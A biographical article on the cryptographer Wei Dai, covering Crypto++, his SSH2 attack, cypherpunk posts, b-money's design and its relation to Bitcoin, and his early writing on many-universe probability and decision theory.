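# Wei Dai: from cypherpunk cryptographer to AI alignment writer

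## Who is Wei Dai, and what did he do as a cryptographer?

Wei Dai is a computer engineer who wrote Crypto++, a free library of cryptographic code. In 1998 he proposed b-money, a digital currency that the Bitcoin white paper later cited. Since 2009 he has published mostly on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, where he writes about decision theory, the nature of philosophy and the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Many readers know only one of these two lines of work. The research organisation Forethought mentions both when introducing an interview with him in *Could AI help solve philosophy* (2026).

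A second cryptographer has the same name. The younger Wei Dai earned a doctorate in computer science at the University of California San Diego and worked at the investment firm Bain Capital Crypto before he became a research partner at 1kx, another investment firm, according to 1kx's *Wei Dai*. His speaker page for an Ethereum conference, Devcon's *Wei Dai*, includes the sentence "He is not the inventor of b-money". Some websites confuse the two men. Traders Union's *Blockchain infrastructure, zero-knowledge cryptography, and emerging technologies by Wei Dai* credits the younger Dai with VMAC, a 2007 algorithm that the older Dai co-wrote. The same page has a news item about companies run by AI agents, which makes the two even easier to confuse. Photographs don't help tell them apart, because the older Dai warned on his home page, *Wei Dai* (2018), that any supposed pictures of him online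 showed other people with his name. Forethought had an AI voice read out the 2026 interview to protect his privacy.

### Keys, signatures and hashes

Nearly everything Dai worked on in the 1990s builds on three inventions. Older ciphers require two people to agree on a shared key before they can write to each other in secret. Public-key encryption, the first of the three inventions, removes that step. Each person generates a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. The best-known system, RSA, relies on multiplying two large prime numbers being easy and recovering them from the product being very hard.

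A key pair can also produce digital signatures. The holder of the private key computes a number from a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the number matches the message. If someone alters a single letter of the message, the check fails. The procedure doesn't require a legal name, so a person who keeps signing with one key builds up a lasting identity, called a digital pseudonym, that rests on the key alone.

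A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same string, or work out the input from the string.

### Education, Microsoft and the patents

The fullest account of Dai's early career is a profile from April 2000, which Bitcoin Wiki's *Wei Dai* reproduces. At the time he sat on the advisory board of VoteHere, an electronic-voting company that has since closed. He had earned a Bachelor of Science in computer science from the University of Washington, with a minor in mathematics. He had worked as a programmer for TerraSciences in Acton, Massachusetts, and then in Microsoft's Cryptography Research Group, where he helped design and implement "cryptosystems for specialized applications". The profile describes the Microsoft job in the past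 tense, so he had left by the spring of 2000.

Two patents assigned to Microsoft came from this work. Benaloh and Dai (1998), in *Computer-implemented method and computer for performing modular reduction*, describe a faster way to find the remainder when one very large number is divided by another. Public-key systems such as RSA do this constantly, because every multiplication roughly doubles the length of a number, which the program then has to shorten. Long division is slow, so Benaloh and Dai's method instead removes the leading digit of the long number and adds back something smaller that leaves the same remainder.

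Suppose, as a decimal example, that the modulus (the number to divide by) is 97, which has two digits. The program works out one constant in advance: the remainder of 1,000 on division by 97, which is 30. To reduce 54,321, it removes the leading 50,000, which is 50 thousands, and adds back 50 times 30, or 1,500. That leaves 5,821. It then removes the leading 5,000 and adds back 5 times 30, which gives 971. All three numbers leave the same remainder, 1, and the program has reached a three-digit number without dividing. A short final step reduces 971 to that remainder. A real computer does the same with 32-bit blocks in place of decimal digits.

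Josh Benaloh, a Microsoft cryptographer, presented the method at the Crypto '95 conference in August 1995. About a week later, Dai (1995) announced it in *fast modular reduction*, a post to the cypherpunks mailing list, where he was then a regular. He said it was 10 to 15% faster than the Montgomery method, an established technique for the same task, and called it "more general and easier to understand". The second patent, for a cryptographic system with fast decryption, was filed in October 1997 and granted in June 2000.

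According to some accounts, Dai graduated just before he proposed b-money in 1998. But Microsoft's lawyers filed the modular reduction patent on 25 August 1995, and according to the VoteHere profile, he worked at TerraSciences before Microsoft. If he graduated in 1998, he did all of this, and released the first version of Crypto++, as a student. That is possible, since students take programming jobs and sometimes appear on patents, but the 1995 filing is good reason to doubt the 1998 date. The year of his degree and the years when he joined and left Microsoft remain unknown, as neither the profile nor the patents give them.

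His later business ties are even vaguer. On his home page, Dai listed two "companies I'm involved with": Bitvise, which makes SSH software for Windows (SSH is the standard protocol for logging in securely to a remote computer), and Mercatoria, a project to build a blockchain that could grow without limit. A reader who had seen his name on the Mercatoria white paper remarked in Dai's public question thread on LessWrong that public information left his level of involvement unclear, and that is still the case.

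### Crypto++ and VMAC

In June 1995, Dai released Crypto++, a C++ library of ready-made code for ciphers, hash functions, signatures and the arithmetic beneath them. Other programs can call this code, so programmers don't have to write their own cryptographic algorithms, which are easy to get subtly wrong. The first version was taken down after RSA Data Security asserted its patent on the RSA algorithm, but version 1.1 was out by November. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* records that Dai announced version 1.1 on the cypherpunk list, asked there in December for a wish list of features, and had reached version 2.1 by May 1996.

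The library's strength was its range of algorithms, which came to include the common ones, many obscure ones, and obsolete ones that Dai and later maintainers kept for compatibility. Its results in speed tests were mixed. Ashraf Abusharekh and Kris Gaj compared the public-key code of eight libraries in 2007 and found that Crypto++ supported the most schemes and ran the slowest. A year later, Timo Bingmann timed block ciphers in seven libraries and found Crypto++ fastest on two of fifteen and average or better on the others. Academics, students, open-source projects and businesses used the library. According to Bitcoin Institute's *Wei Dai*, so did Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin, whose first release of the software depended on Crypto++ code.

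The licence helped because Dai claimed copyright only in the collection as a whole and placed the individual files in the public domain, so anyone could copy a single routine into another program. Three versions also passed the US government's validation tests for cryptographic modules between 2003 and 2007, but the validation programme moved them to its historical list in 2016, and the library no longer counts as validated. Dai stepped away in June 2015 to work on other projects, and volunteers have maintained Crypto++ since. They released several versions from 2018 onward, the latest being 8.9 in October 2023.

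Dai also designed VMAC with Ted Krovetz, and they published it in April 2007. VMAC is a message authentication code designed to be fast. The sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender attaches a short tag computed from the key and the message, and the receiver recomputes the tag to detect tampering. A paper that August gave the formal security analysis. In 2008 Dai published collisions (pairs of different inputs that produce the same output) for two weakened versions of the hash function CubeHash.

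### The attack on SSH2

Other cryptographers remember Dai for the weakness in version 2 of SSH that he described on 6 February 2002 in *an attack against SSH2 protocol* (Dai, 2002).

The weakness lies in the way SSH2 strung blocks of text together. A block cipher encrypts a fixed amount of text at a time, typically 64 or 128 bits. Used naively, it turns identical blocks of plaintext into identical blocks of ciphertext, and an eavesdropper can see the repetition. Cipher block chaining, or CBC, hides it. Before encrypting each block, the sender combines it with the previous block of ciphertext by XOR, an operation that compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. In symbols, with P for plaintext and C for ciphertext:

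`C_j = Encrypt(P_j XOR C_(j−1))`

The first block has no predecessor, so the sender needs a starting value, called the initialization vector. The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway, whom Dai credits at the top of his post, had already observed that CBC is insecure if an attacker can predict this value before choosing some of the text to be encrypted. Dai realized that this applied to SSH2, which used the last ciphertext block of one packet as the starting value for the next. An attacker watching the network would already have seen that block.

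Now suppose the attacker suspects that an earlier secret block, P_i, was some particular text x. The attacker arranges for the victim's software to encrypt this block next:

`P_j = x XOR C_(i−1) XOR C_(j−1)`

XORing with the same string twice cancels it out. When the software XORs P_j with C_(j−1), as CBC requires, the two copies of C_(j−1) cancel, and x XOR C_(i−1) goes into the cipher. If the guess was right, the cipher received the same input the first time, so it produces the same ciphertext. The attacker can therefore check the guess by comparing C_j with C_i, without learning the key.

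To illustrate with four-bit blocks, suppose a user has sent either 1011, meaning yes, or 1010, meaning no. The ciphertext block just before the answer was 0110, and the answer itself was encrypted as 0011. The most recent ciphertext block is now 1000. To test "yes", the attacker computes 1011 XOR 0110 XOR 1000, which is 0101, and gets the software to encrypt that. The software first XORs 0101 with 1000, so the input to the cipher is 1101. If the answer was yes, its input to the cipher was also 1101 (1011 XOR 0110), so the output is 0011 again and the attacker knows the answer. If the answer was no, its input was 1100, and the two ciphertexts differ because a block cipher never maps two inputs to the same output under one key.

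An attacker needs a way to insert text into someone else's encrypted connection. SSH2 provided one because it carries several channels over a single connection under a single key, so anyone who can feed data into one channel can attack the others. Dai acknowledged that the attacker would have to wait for at least 65,536 packets on average. Each packet starts with four bytes that state its length, and if packets never exceed 2^16 bytes, the first two of those bytes are always zero. The attack can proceed only when the formula produces a block that also starts with two zero bytes. Dai still thought success was "very possible" in some situations, and he proposed that SSH2 replace CBC with other ways of chaining blocks. Until then, users could switch to ARC4, a cipher that does not work in blocks.

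Nazario (2002), in *Re: ssh*, forwarded Dai's post the same day to a list about software vulnerabilities, for "paranoid users". The SSH working group was more skeptical, and two days later one member, Bill (2002), in *Re: an attack against SSH2 protocol*, called the attack "extremely narrow". He read it as a way to check a guess about only the block just before the injected text. He pointed out that SSH2 already ended each packet with at least four bytes of random padding, which cut the odds of a correct guess to one in 2^32 at best, and said a full block of padding would make the attack pointless. He also doubted the advice about ARC4, which had a known weakness as SSH used it. His point about ARC4 was fair, but his padding argument is weaker, because in Dai's formula the guessed block can be any earlier block under the same key, and random bytes at the end of a packet do not protect the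 blocks before them.

The same flaw existed in SSL and TLS, the protocols that encrypt web traffic. In 2006 Gregory Bard, a mathematician at the University of Maryland, described a guess-testing attack on them that could recover a secret if the attacker could narrow it to between two and a thousand candidates. This might work for a PIN or a yes-or-no answer, but not for a long random password. Juliano Rizzo and Thai Duong removed that limit in 2011 with BEAST, short for Browser Exploit Against SSL/TLS. They ran code in the victim's browser that made it send requests to a secure site, each with the victim's secret login cookie attached. By changing the length of the requests, they shifted the cookie until a block held only one byte they did not know. They tested the 256 possible values of that byte, then moved the boundary along by one and started on the next.

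Rogaway first made the general observation behind BEAST. Dai turned it into an explicit test against SSH2, a widely used protocol, in a post that never mentions the web. Bard then applied the idea to web encryption, and Rizzo and Duong made it practical. Bitcoin Wiki oversimplifies this history by crediting Dai with identifying the vulnerability.

### On the cypherpunk list

The cypherpunks were a loose movement around a mailing list begun in 1992, whose members wanted to protect privacy and limit state power through cryptography. Timothy May, their most prolific theorist, had written *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* in mid-1988. It deliberately imitates Marx and Engels, opening with "A specter is haunting the modern world, the specter of crypto anarchy." By crypto-anarchy, May meant communities whose members deal with one another under untraceable pseudonyms. If a government cannot find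 out who is trading or where, it cannot tax, license or arrest the traders.

In *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities*, May describes the American government's countermeasures at the time, including a law to keep telephone networks open to wiretaps and the Clipper chip, an encryption device to which the authorities would hold spare keys. He expected people to get around all of them. In *CP FAQ*, his long guide to the mailing list, he conceded that not everybody on the list shared his politics.

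Dai's best-known words come from this setting, but they usually circulate without their context. Bitcoin Explorer prints them as a personal creed, which says that every government has sooner or later tried to reduce its subjects' freedom, and so "we'll develop the technology that will make it impossible for the government to succeed". In the original post, *law vs technology*, Dai (February 1995) introduced these lines as a belief he had been assuming, "perhaps incorrectly", that most cypherpunks held. On this view, lobbying matters only because it delays the crackdown until the tools are in wide use. Dai gives no sign of rejecting the view, but he then makes his own argument for readers who do not accept it.

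It is an argument about whether someone with limited time to give to privacy should spend it building tools or trying to persuade the government. Organisations such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation already had many people doing the persuading, and far fewer people were building tools, so one more person would achieve more by building. (Dai mixed up "former" and "latter" and wrote the opposite. The reply *Re: law vs technology* (1995) corrected him and agreed with the argument.) This claim is more modest than the famous lines, and it depends on how many people were doing each kind of work. If everyone had been writing code and nobody lobbying, the same reasoning would have favoured lobbying. Dai returned to the struggle with the state in September 1997, in a post that assumed a ban on cryptography was inevitable and explored why cypherpunks might prefer it to come early.

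He took his own advice. Timelines Wiki lists dozens of threads he started on the list between August 1994 and November 1998, a large share of them about tools. The earliest, which included source code, is about trusted time-stamping, in which a service certifies that a document existed on a certain date. The service can do this by signing the document's hash, without reading the document. In January and February 1995 he turned to anonymity and looked for weaknesses in existing designs, including cryptographer David Chaum's "mix", a relay that collects messages, shuffles them and sends them on so that an observer cannot match senders with recipients.

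In a 1995 post about Vernor Vinge's science-fiction novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Dai noted that groups of minds or machines work well together only if they can exchange a lot of information quickly. Shuffling made anonymous e-mail even slower than ordinary e-mail, so he concluded that "an organization of anonymous agents will not work as efficiently" as one whose members do not mind being known. This was awkward for a crypto-anarchist, since it meant that the untraceable communities May hoped for would start at a disadvantage against ordinary firms and states.

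Dai developed PipeNet over the next few years to address this handicap. He describes it as a protocol for "low-latency anonymous communication", meaning without long delays. Messages pass through a chain of relays under layers of encryption, and the links carry a constant stream of traffic whether or not anyone is sending a message. An eavesdropper therefore can't use the timing of packets to learn who is talking to whom. The constant stream uses extra bandwidth, since most of it is filler. Version 1.1 dates from around August 1996. Dai later published two attacks on a similar protocol that Freedom, a commercial privacy service, had used.

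Anonymity also makes it hard to trust a trading partner. No court can reach the person behind an untraceable key, so a cheat can walk away. The cypherpunks usually answered that people would protect their reputations. A pseudonym with years of honest dealing behind it is valuable, so its owner will not throw it away for a small gain. Dai asked about this in September 1995 and posted "towards a theory of reputation" in November. Other threads discussed anonymous cash, anonymous credit and the costs of doing business in anonymous markets. Dai had noticed another possible answer in Vinge's novel, the private arbitration organisation, along with Vinge's suggestion that such bodies would come to resemble armies.

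On 26 November 1998, Dai sent the cypherpunks mailing list a message headed "PipeNet 1.1 and b-money". PipeNet would let people using pseudonyms communicate with each other, and b-money would let them pay each other and enforce their contracts.

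## How was b-money meant to work, and what did Bitcoin take from it?

Dai announced b-money in *PipeNet 1.1 and b-money* (1998), a message that gave it one sentence of its own. The rest is mostly about attacks on his earlier PipeNet design and how the new version stopped them. Readers had to visit his website to learn more about b-money. Adam Back, a cryptographer known for Hashcash, a scheme that makes senders of junk e-mail spend computing time, forwarded the full text to the list on 5 December 1998. A wider discussion followed, according to Bitcoin Archive's *Wei Dai's original b-money announcement alongside PipeNet 1.1* (1998).

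Dai's *b-money* addresses a gap in May's crypto-anarchy. Being untraceable protects its members from violence, but to cooperate they also need money and a way to enforce contracts. Governments had traditionally supplied both, but only to people and firms with a legal identity. Until then, Dai wrote, it had not been clear "even theoretically" how a crypto-anarchy could operate. He assumed an untraceable network like PipeNet, on which people sign every message with their pseudonym's key. He described two protocols, warning that the first was impractical and served mainly to motivate the second.

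### The first protocol

In the first protocol, every participant keeps a separate database of how much money each pseudonym has, and there is no bank. Together, these databases determine what each pseudonym owns. The protocol consists of rules for when everyone should change the entries.

Anyone can create money by broadcasting the solution to a computational problem that nobody has solved before. It must be easy to tell how much computing the solution took, and the solution must have no other use. If the solution had another use, the solver could also sell it, and would then be getting the money for less than the cost of the computing. A suitable problem would be to find a number that, when hashed with a given text, produces a string starting with 30 zero bits. The only known method is trial and error, which takes about a billion attempts on average, while checking the answer takes one.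 Such a solution is called a proof of work.

The number of new units depends on the cost of the computing, measured in standard baskets of commodities. In Dai's example, a problem takes 100 hours on the computer that solves it most economically, and those hours cost as much as three baskets, so everyone credits the solver with 3 units. If cheaper computers later halved that cost, an equally hard problem would earn 1.5 units.

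Under this rule, people who create money only break even, and the value of a unit is limited. If units traded for two baskets each, people could spend one basket on computing, receive a unit worth two, and repeat until the extra money had pushed the price back down. Bitcoin Magazine's *The Genesis Files* concludes that b-money should have had a stable value, but the mechanism only corrects rises in value. If a unit fell below one basket, people would stop creating money, but the protocol has no routine way to take units out of circulation.

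To pay Bob, Alice signs and broadcasts the message "I give X units of money to KB", where KB is Bob's public key. Everyone deducts X from her account and adds it to his. If she doesn't have enough, they ignore the message.

Contracts use the same databases. In Dai's sample contract, KA promises to send KB the solution to a problem before 1 January 2000, KB promises to pay 100 units by the same date, and KC agrees to arbitrate. KA also agrees to pay up to 1,000 units if it defaults, KB up to 200 and KC up to 500. Once all three have broadcast their signatures, everyone moves these sums, 1,700 units in total, from the parties' accounts to a special account for that contract. If one party can't cover its share, everyone reverses the transfers and the contract never takes effect.

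If the deal goes well, the parties broadcast signed messages confirming it and everyone returns the deposits. If KA instead fails to deliver and the parties agree on 300 units in compensation, KA gets back 700, and KB and KC get 500 each. KA can't escape the debt by abandoning the pseudonym, because the money left its account at the start. But KA has to tie up 1,000 units to make a sale worth 100.

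The arbitrator cannot impose a settlement. If the parties still disagree, each broadcasts a proposed settlement with arguments and evidence. Every participant then decides independently who owes what and edits their own database to match.

### The second protocol

In the second protocol, only some of the participants, called servers, keep the accounts. They communicate over a broadcast channel like Usenet, a network of discussion groups whose computers passed posts to each other. The messages look the same as before, but Alice and Bob now check with a random selection of servers that her payment went through.

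Servers could cheat, so each must deposit money in a special account that can be used for fines and for rewards for proof of misconduct. Each server must also regularly publish its records of who owns money and how much money people have created. Participants check their own balances and add up everyone's. If the records show 1,000 units created but the balances add up to 1,050, somebody has invented 50 units. Dai claimed that this check would prevent the servers from expanding the money supply "permanently and costlessly", even if they all colluded.

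Bitcoin Magazine compares this arrangement to proof of stake, in which some later currencies, including Ethereum's ether, let people help maintain the record if they put up money they can lose. The two are loosely similar, but Dai did not explain how to choose the servers, or who would judge a charge of misconduct and collect the fine.

### Keeping the records in agreement

Suppose Alice has 10 units and broadcasts two messages at almost the same time, one giving all 10 to Bob and the other giving all 10 to Carol. Participants who hear Bob's message first credit Bob and ignore the second payment, because Alice has nothing left. Participants who hear Carol's first do the opposite. All the participants have followed the rules, but their accounts now conflict, and Alice may have collected goods from both Bob and Carol. This is called double-spending.

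The first protocol avoids the problem by assuming a broadcast channel that is "synchronous and unjammable", which means that everybody hears each message at the same time and nobody can block one. Real networks have delays and failures, which is why Dai called the protocol impractical. The second protocol leaves fewer databases to reconcile but has no rule for reconciling them. If half of the servers Bob asks confirm his payment and half don't, he has no way to tell which half is right. The servers' deposits don't solve this either, since a server that happened to hear Carol's message first has done nothing wrong.

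Other parts of the design depend on agreement. Participants who judge a contract dispute differently record different account balances. They also have to agree on what computations cost, which Dai called "one of the more problematic parts" of the protocol, because computers improve quickly and not always in public.

In an appendix he suggested an auction instead. The account keepers first try to agree on a quota of money to create in the next period. People then bid by naming an amount of money and a problem of publicly agreed difficulty that they will solve to get it. Suppose the quota is 500 units. Ann offers 900 units of computing work for 300 units of money, Ben offers 400 for 200, and Cy offers 300 for 300. Ann and Ben offer the most work per unit of money, so they get the new money if they broadcast their solutions. If Ann doesn't deliver, Ben and Cy get it. With the auction, nobody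 has to estimate the price of computing, but the account keepers still have to settle on a quota, and Dai had each of them broadcast its own figure whether or not they reached a consensus.

Back raised other objections in December 1998, which Bitcoin Institute's *Adam Back's b-money critique* (1998) summarizes. People who bought b-money or cashed it out through ordinary, traceable payment systems would reveal their identity. The system would also waste resources equal to the value of all b-money in circulation, since each unit has to cost as much to make as it is worth.

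Dai replied on 7 December that the waste would be smaller if people created the money gradually, as the b-money economy grew. He also suggested enlarging the standard basket at a fixed rate every year. Each unit would then buy more over time, so the economy would need fewer units, although prices from different years would be harder to compare.

### How Bitcoin differs

Satoshi Nakamoto published the Bitcoin paper in October 2008. Dai had used proof of work only to create money, while Nakamoto also used it to keep the records in agreement. Computers on the network, called nodes, collect new transactions into a block, add the hash of the previous block, and search for a number that gives the whole block a hash of the required form. The first node to find one broadcasts its block, and the others check it and start work on the next. If two versions of the chain exist, nodes follow the longer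 one. Alice's two payments may reach some nodes in one order and some in the other, but a valid chain can include only one of them.

To reverse a payment, an attacker has to redo the block that contains it and every block since, and then overtake the honest nodes. The Bitcoin drafts that *Wei Dai/Satoshi Nakamoto 2009 Bitcoin emails* compares include a formula for the chance of ever catching up from z blocks behind. Let p be the probability that an honest node finds the next block and q the probability that the attacker does. If p is greater than q, the chance is:

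`(q/p)^z`

An attacker with 10% of the computing power who is six blocks behind has a (1/9)^6 chance of ever catching up, or about one in 531,000. An attacker with at least half the computing power is certain to catch up eventually. Bitcoin can therefore work without a perfect broadcast channel, but only if honest nodes have most of the computing power.

Bitcoin also records money differently. Hal Finney, a cryptographer who took an early interest in the project, described it as "transaction/coin based rather than account based". B-money lists a balance for every pseudonym, while in Bitcoin each payment uses up specific coins from earlier payments and creates new ones. If Alice has a coin worth 5 and pays Bob 2, her transaction uses up the old coin and creates one worth 2 for Bob and one worth 3 for herself. Nobody can use the old coin again. The payment message in Dai's text has no serial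 number, so b-money would need a further rule to stop Bob from broadcasting Alice's message again and collecting twice.

The third difference is the money supply. Bitcoin began by issuing 50 coins with each block, and the number per block falls over time so that the total will never quite reach 21 million. If demand pushes up the price, more people compete to find blocks, blocks arrive faster, and the network makes the problem harder until the pace returns to normal. New coins stay on schedule, so a rise in demand raises the price, whereas in b-money it would mostly have led people to create more money.

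Nakamoto's rule is easier to run without anyone in charge. Nodes can calculate the difficulty from the timing of past blocks, which is recorded in the chain they share. Dai's rule requires everyone to agree on commodity prices and the cheapest available computer, which nodes can't look up in the chain.

### Nakamoto's emails

Back cited b-money on a mailing list in September 1999 with a misspelled web address, which Dai corrected in *Re: Ecash without a mint* (1999). On 20 August 2008, Nakamoto sent Back a draft of the Bitcoin paper to check a citation of Hashcash. Back replied that Dai's proposal sounded related. Nakamoto answered on 21 August that the b-money page was unfamiliar, but that "my ideas start from exactly that point". Nakamoto said the main addition was to use proof of work to timestamp transactions "instead of Usenet".

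The next day Nakamoto emailed Dai to ask when he had published b-money, and guessed 2006. Nakamoto wrote that the forthcoming paper "expands on your ideas into a complete working system". Dai replied with links to the 1998 announcement and discussion, and said he would send any comments or questions he had. The finished paper lists b-money, with the correct year, as its first reference.

On 10 January 2009, Nakamoto wrote to Dai again to say that the software was out and that it "achieves nearly all the goals you set out to solve". Contracts were the main omission. Nakamoto said that the network could support them but that the focus for now was on money and transactions.

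Dai has said since at least 2011 that Nakamoto reinvented the idea before reading about b-money. The order of events supports this, because by the time Back mentioned b-money, Nakamoto had a complete draft and had told Back that the program was nearly finished. Nakamoto's phrase "expands on your ideas" therefore makes more sense as a polite way to tell a stranger how the two systems compare than as a sign that he started from b-money. But the only evidence that the b-money page was new to Nakamoto is his own word, and people had discussed its ideas on public lists for ten years, so he could have picked some of them up second-hand.

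Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist who claimed to be Nakamoto, said that Dai had helped him and let him use Dai's code. The English High Court heard evidence on the claim in *COPA -v- Wright* (2024). Dai declined to give a witness statement but answered the lawyers' questions by email. He wrote that it "seems wrong that I profoundly impacted Satoshi's thinking" and that he had never directly supplied any code.

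Mr Justice Mellor accepted Dai's evidence and found that Wright had made up the whole account. One paper that Wright had connected with Dai, about communication in building design, was by another Wei Dai, at a research organisation in Australia. Dai did confirm that Nakamoto had used his implementation of SHA-256, a standard hash function, and had "probably just downloaded" it from Crypto++. On this evidence, Bitcoin used Dai's code, but its design probably did not come from him.

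### Why Dai stopped, and what he thought of Bitcoin

Dai never tried to build b-money. In 2014 Dominic Frisby, who was writing a book about Bitcoin, asked him why. Dai answered on LessWrong that b-money was not yet a complete practical design (*All of frizzers's Comments + Replies*; frizzers is Frisby's username). He said he hadn't developed it further because he was already "somewhat disillusioned with cryptoanarchy" when he completed the proposal, and because he hadn't foreseen that such a system could attract much interest beyond a few committed cypherpunks.

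This is hard to reconcile with the opening of the 1998 text, where he says he is fascinated by crypto-anarchy. But his reply to Back, written less than two weeks after the announcement, supports the later account. In it he predicted that b-money would "at most be a niche currency/contract enforcement mechanism" for people who could not or did not want to use the government's.

Dai was also slow to take an interest in Bitcoin. In February 2011 a LessWrong user posing as an AI asked him, "Can you change the rules of Bitcoin to help us?" Dai replied that his connection with the project was "quite limited". He had already heard of Bitcoin, but nobody could make large profits from creating money in his own version, so he had not looked into whether they could in Bitcoin. The discussion changed his mind, and he bought a graphics card and started mining (competing to find blocks). He warned readers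 that he had not analysed the protocol's security and that few other cryptographers had. He later described turning about $300 into a six-figure sum, according to Bitcoin Archive's *Wei Dai clarifies his connection to Bitcoin and begins mining* (2011).

Dai mainly criticized Bitcoin's fixed supply. In a LessWrong comment of 20 April 2013, reposted as *Wei Dai's comments on Bitcoin*, he called Bitcoin a major technical and conceptual advance. But he considered its monetary policy a failure, because the price swung so much that users had to accept the risk or pay to protect themselves against it. He also worried that Bitcoin might be unable to grow very large but still keep a better currency from replacing it. In the same discussion, he acknowledged that the policy seemed close to ideal for getting Bitcoin started.

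Dai thought this might be partly his fault, since he had never sent Nakamoto comments on the draft and might have talked him out of a fixed supply. (Bitcoin Magazine says he did not answer Nakamoto's email, but he did supply the date.) Still, he probably could not have offered a better rule that was ready to use. To keep the price stable, the network would need reliable information about outside prices, and b-money had no good way to agree on that.

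### Nakamoto's identity and the wei

Journalists have named Dai as a possible Nakamoto. When The Sunday Times asked him in 2014, he denied it. In his public question thread that year, Dai said he thought Nakamoto was probably one person.

He also ruled out Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who had designed a similar system called bit gold. Szabo regards bit gold as at least independent of b-money, so Dai saw no reason for Szabo to write privately that Bitcoin expanded on Dai's ideas, or to cite b-money and leave out his own work. Dai added that Szabo is not known for programming in C++, the language of the first Bitcoin software, and that Nakamoto's writing does not read like Szabo's.

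Ethereum, a later blockchain that can also run programs, has a unit of its currency, ether, named after Dai. The Ethereum Foundation's *Technical intro to ether* defines the wei as the smallest possible amount of ether, with 10^18 wei to one ether. Werkheiser explains in *What is WEI?* that the name honours Dai for b-money. Szabo and Finney also have units named after them, and the Ethereum Homestead documentation lists a szabo as 10^12 wei and a finney as 10^15.

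## How did puzzles about many universes lead him to a new decision theory?

While working on anonymous communication, Dai also wrote about copied minds and other universes. In 1997 he began posting to the Extropians list, whose members hoped that technology would free people from their biological limits. Timelines Wiki lists a thread of 20 September called "copying related probability question" and one of 24 September about the Singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence transforms the world. On 22 September he also wrote to the cypherpunks about encouraging digital pseudonyms.

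In January 1998, members of the Extropians mailing list discussed the idea that all possible universes exist. Dai (1998), in *Re: algorithmic complexity of God*, wrote that the idea was probably old but that people had only recently realized it had "non-trivial implications". He doubted that the list was the right place to discuss them, and on 15 January, ten months before b-money, he announced a new one, everything-list. Dai (1998), in *ANNOUNCE*, suggested opening questions, including what the set of all possible universes is and how likely one is to live in a particular universe. He also recommended papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and the physicist Max Tegmark.

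Probability is hard to understand if every possible universe exists. Normally, a coin has an even chance of landing heads because it might land either way and will land only one way. But if every possible universe exists, the coin lands heads in some, lands tails in others, and turns into a rabbit in others still. All of these outcomes happen, so it is unclear what could make one more probable than another. Counting universes doesn't help, because there are infinitely many of each kind. Members of the list therefore looked for a "measure", a rule that gives each universe or experience a weight.

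In January 1999 Dai pointed out that if every conscious experience had the same measure, there could be only finitely many of them. Equal weights won't work because a fixed total shared equally among infinitely many experiences leaves each with nothing. *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?* (15 January 1999) quotes his message.

### Weighting experiences by simplicity

A day earlier, in *consciousness based on information or computation?*, Dai (1999) had considered a computer running a conscious AI program. Running the same program on a second identical computer should double the measure of the AI's experiences. He then considered a second computer that only copies the first one's memory after every step. This would double the measure if consciousness depends on information, but add nothing if it depends on computation.

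Dai seems to have proposed his own answer on 21 January, in the same thread. Hal Finney later set it out in *Summary of UDASSA*. The initials stand for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". The universal distribution weights each pattern of information by the chance that a computer running a random program would output it. The self-selection assumption is that you should treat your present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments, with heavier ones more likely to be drawn.

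Suppose you write programs by flipping a coin, with heads for 1 and tails for 0. If the shortest program that outputs one experience is 10 bits long, you have a 1 in 1,024 chance of writing it. If another experience needs 13 bits, the chance is 1 in 8,192. The first experience has eight times the weight. In general, if K is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, the weight is roughly:

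`weight(x) = 2^(−K)`

Real experiences would need far longer programs, but the ratio depends only on the difference in length. The weights add up to a finite total, even for infinitely many experiences. A universe with a few simple laws has a shorter description than one full of exceptions, so people should expect to see coins behave normally.

Finney (30 January 1999), in *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?*, described a problem that Dai's proposal had to overcome. A very short program that just counts upwards will eventually print every pattern, including a complete record of any mind, which seems to imply that we are probably products of such a program. However, to output only one mind, the program must also specify where in the count that mind appears, and that number is about as long as the record itself. Finney suspected that the shortest programs for observers like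 us instead have two parts, one that generates a universe with simple laws and one that locates the observer inside it.

The list discussed a strange consequence of the locating part. A large, unique arrow pointing at you would make you easier to find, so it would shorten the program and increase your measure. In *What are the consequences of UD+ASSA?* (2007), Dai accepted that the theory might imply a preference for having such an arrow, but not that the arrow would be worth building. By then he had given up the theory for other reasons.

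### From probabilities to choices

Dai was cautious about the random draw from the start. In a message quoted by Finney (27 January 1999), Dai compared it to a hand of cards. Once you have seen your cards, knowing how the dealer shuffled helps explain why you hold them, but it won't help you play.

Anthropic reasoning draws conclusions from the fact that one exists as a particular observer. A further problem is that these conclusions depend on the choice of reference class, the group of observers from which the reasoner imagines being drawn. This could be all humans, all conscious beings or only beings who think about such questions. In *no need for anthropic reasoning*, Dai (2001) proposed doing without anthropic reasoning. He imagined an oracle, a machine with no consciousness, that answers questions to achieve some goal. It simulates all possible worlds and finds every instance of itself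 that is about to answer the same question. For each possible answer, it works out what would happen if all those instances gave that answer, then picks the one that best achieves its goal.

People can do the same. Suppose someone offers you a bet that wins $3 on heads and loses $1 on tails, and you can't tell which way the coin has landed. You have indistinguishable counterparts in worlds where it landed heads and in worlds where it landed tails. If all of you accept, you gain $3 in the heads worlds and lose $1 in the tails worlds, so you only have to decide whether you like that trade.

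The physicist Jacques Mallah objected that you still need to know how much measure each kind of world has. Dai replied that people can care about any feature of the whole structure of worlds, and that only a decision theory constrains anthropic reasoning: "You might as well believe anything if it has no effect on your actions." Finney was not convinced. In *relevance of the real measure* (2001), he described a gambler who cares only about what happens if an unlikely outcome occurs, and so bets everything on it. The gambler is consistent, but will probably experience the other outcome and regret the bet.

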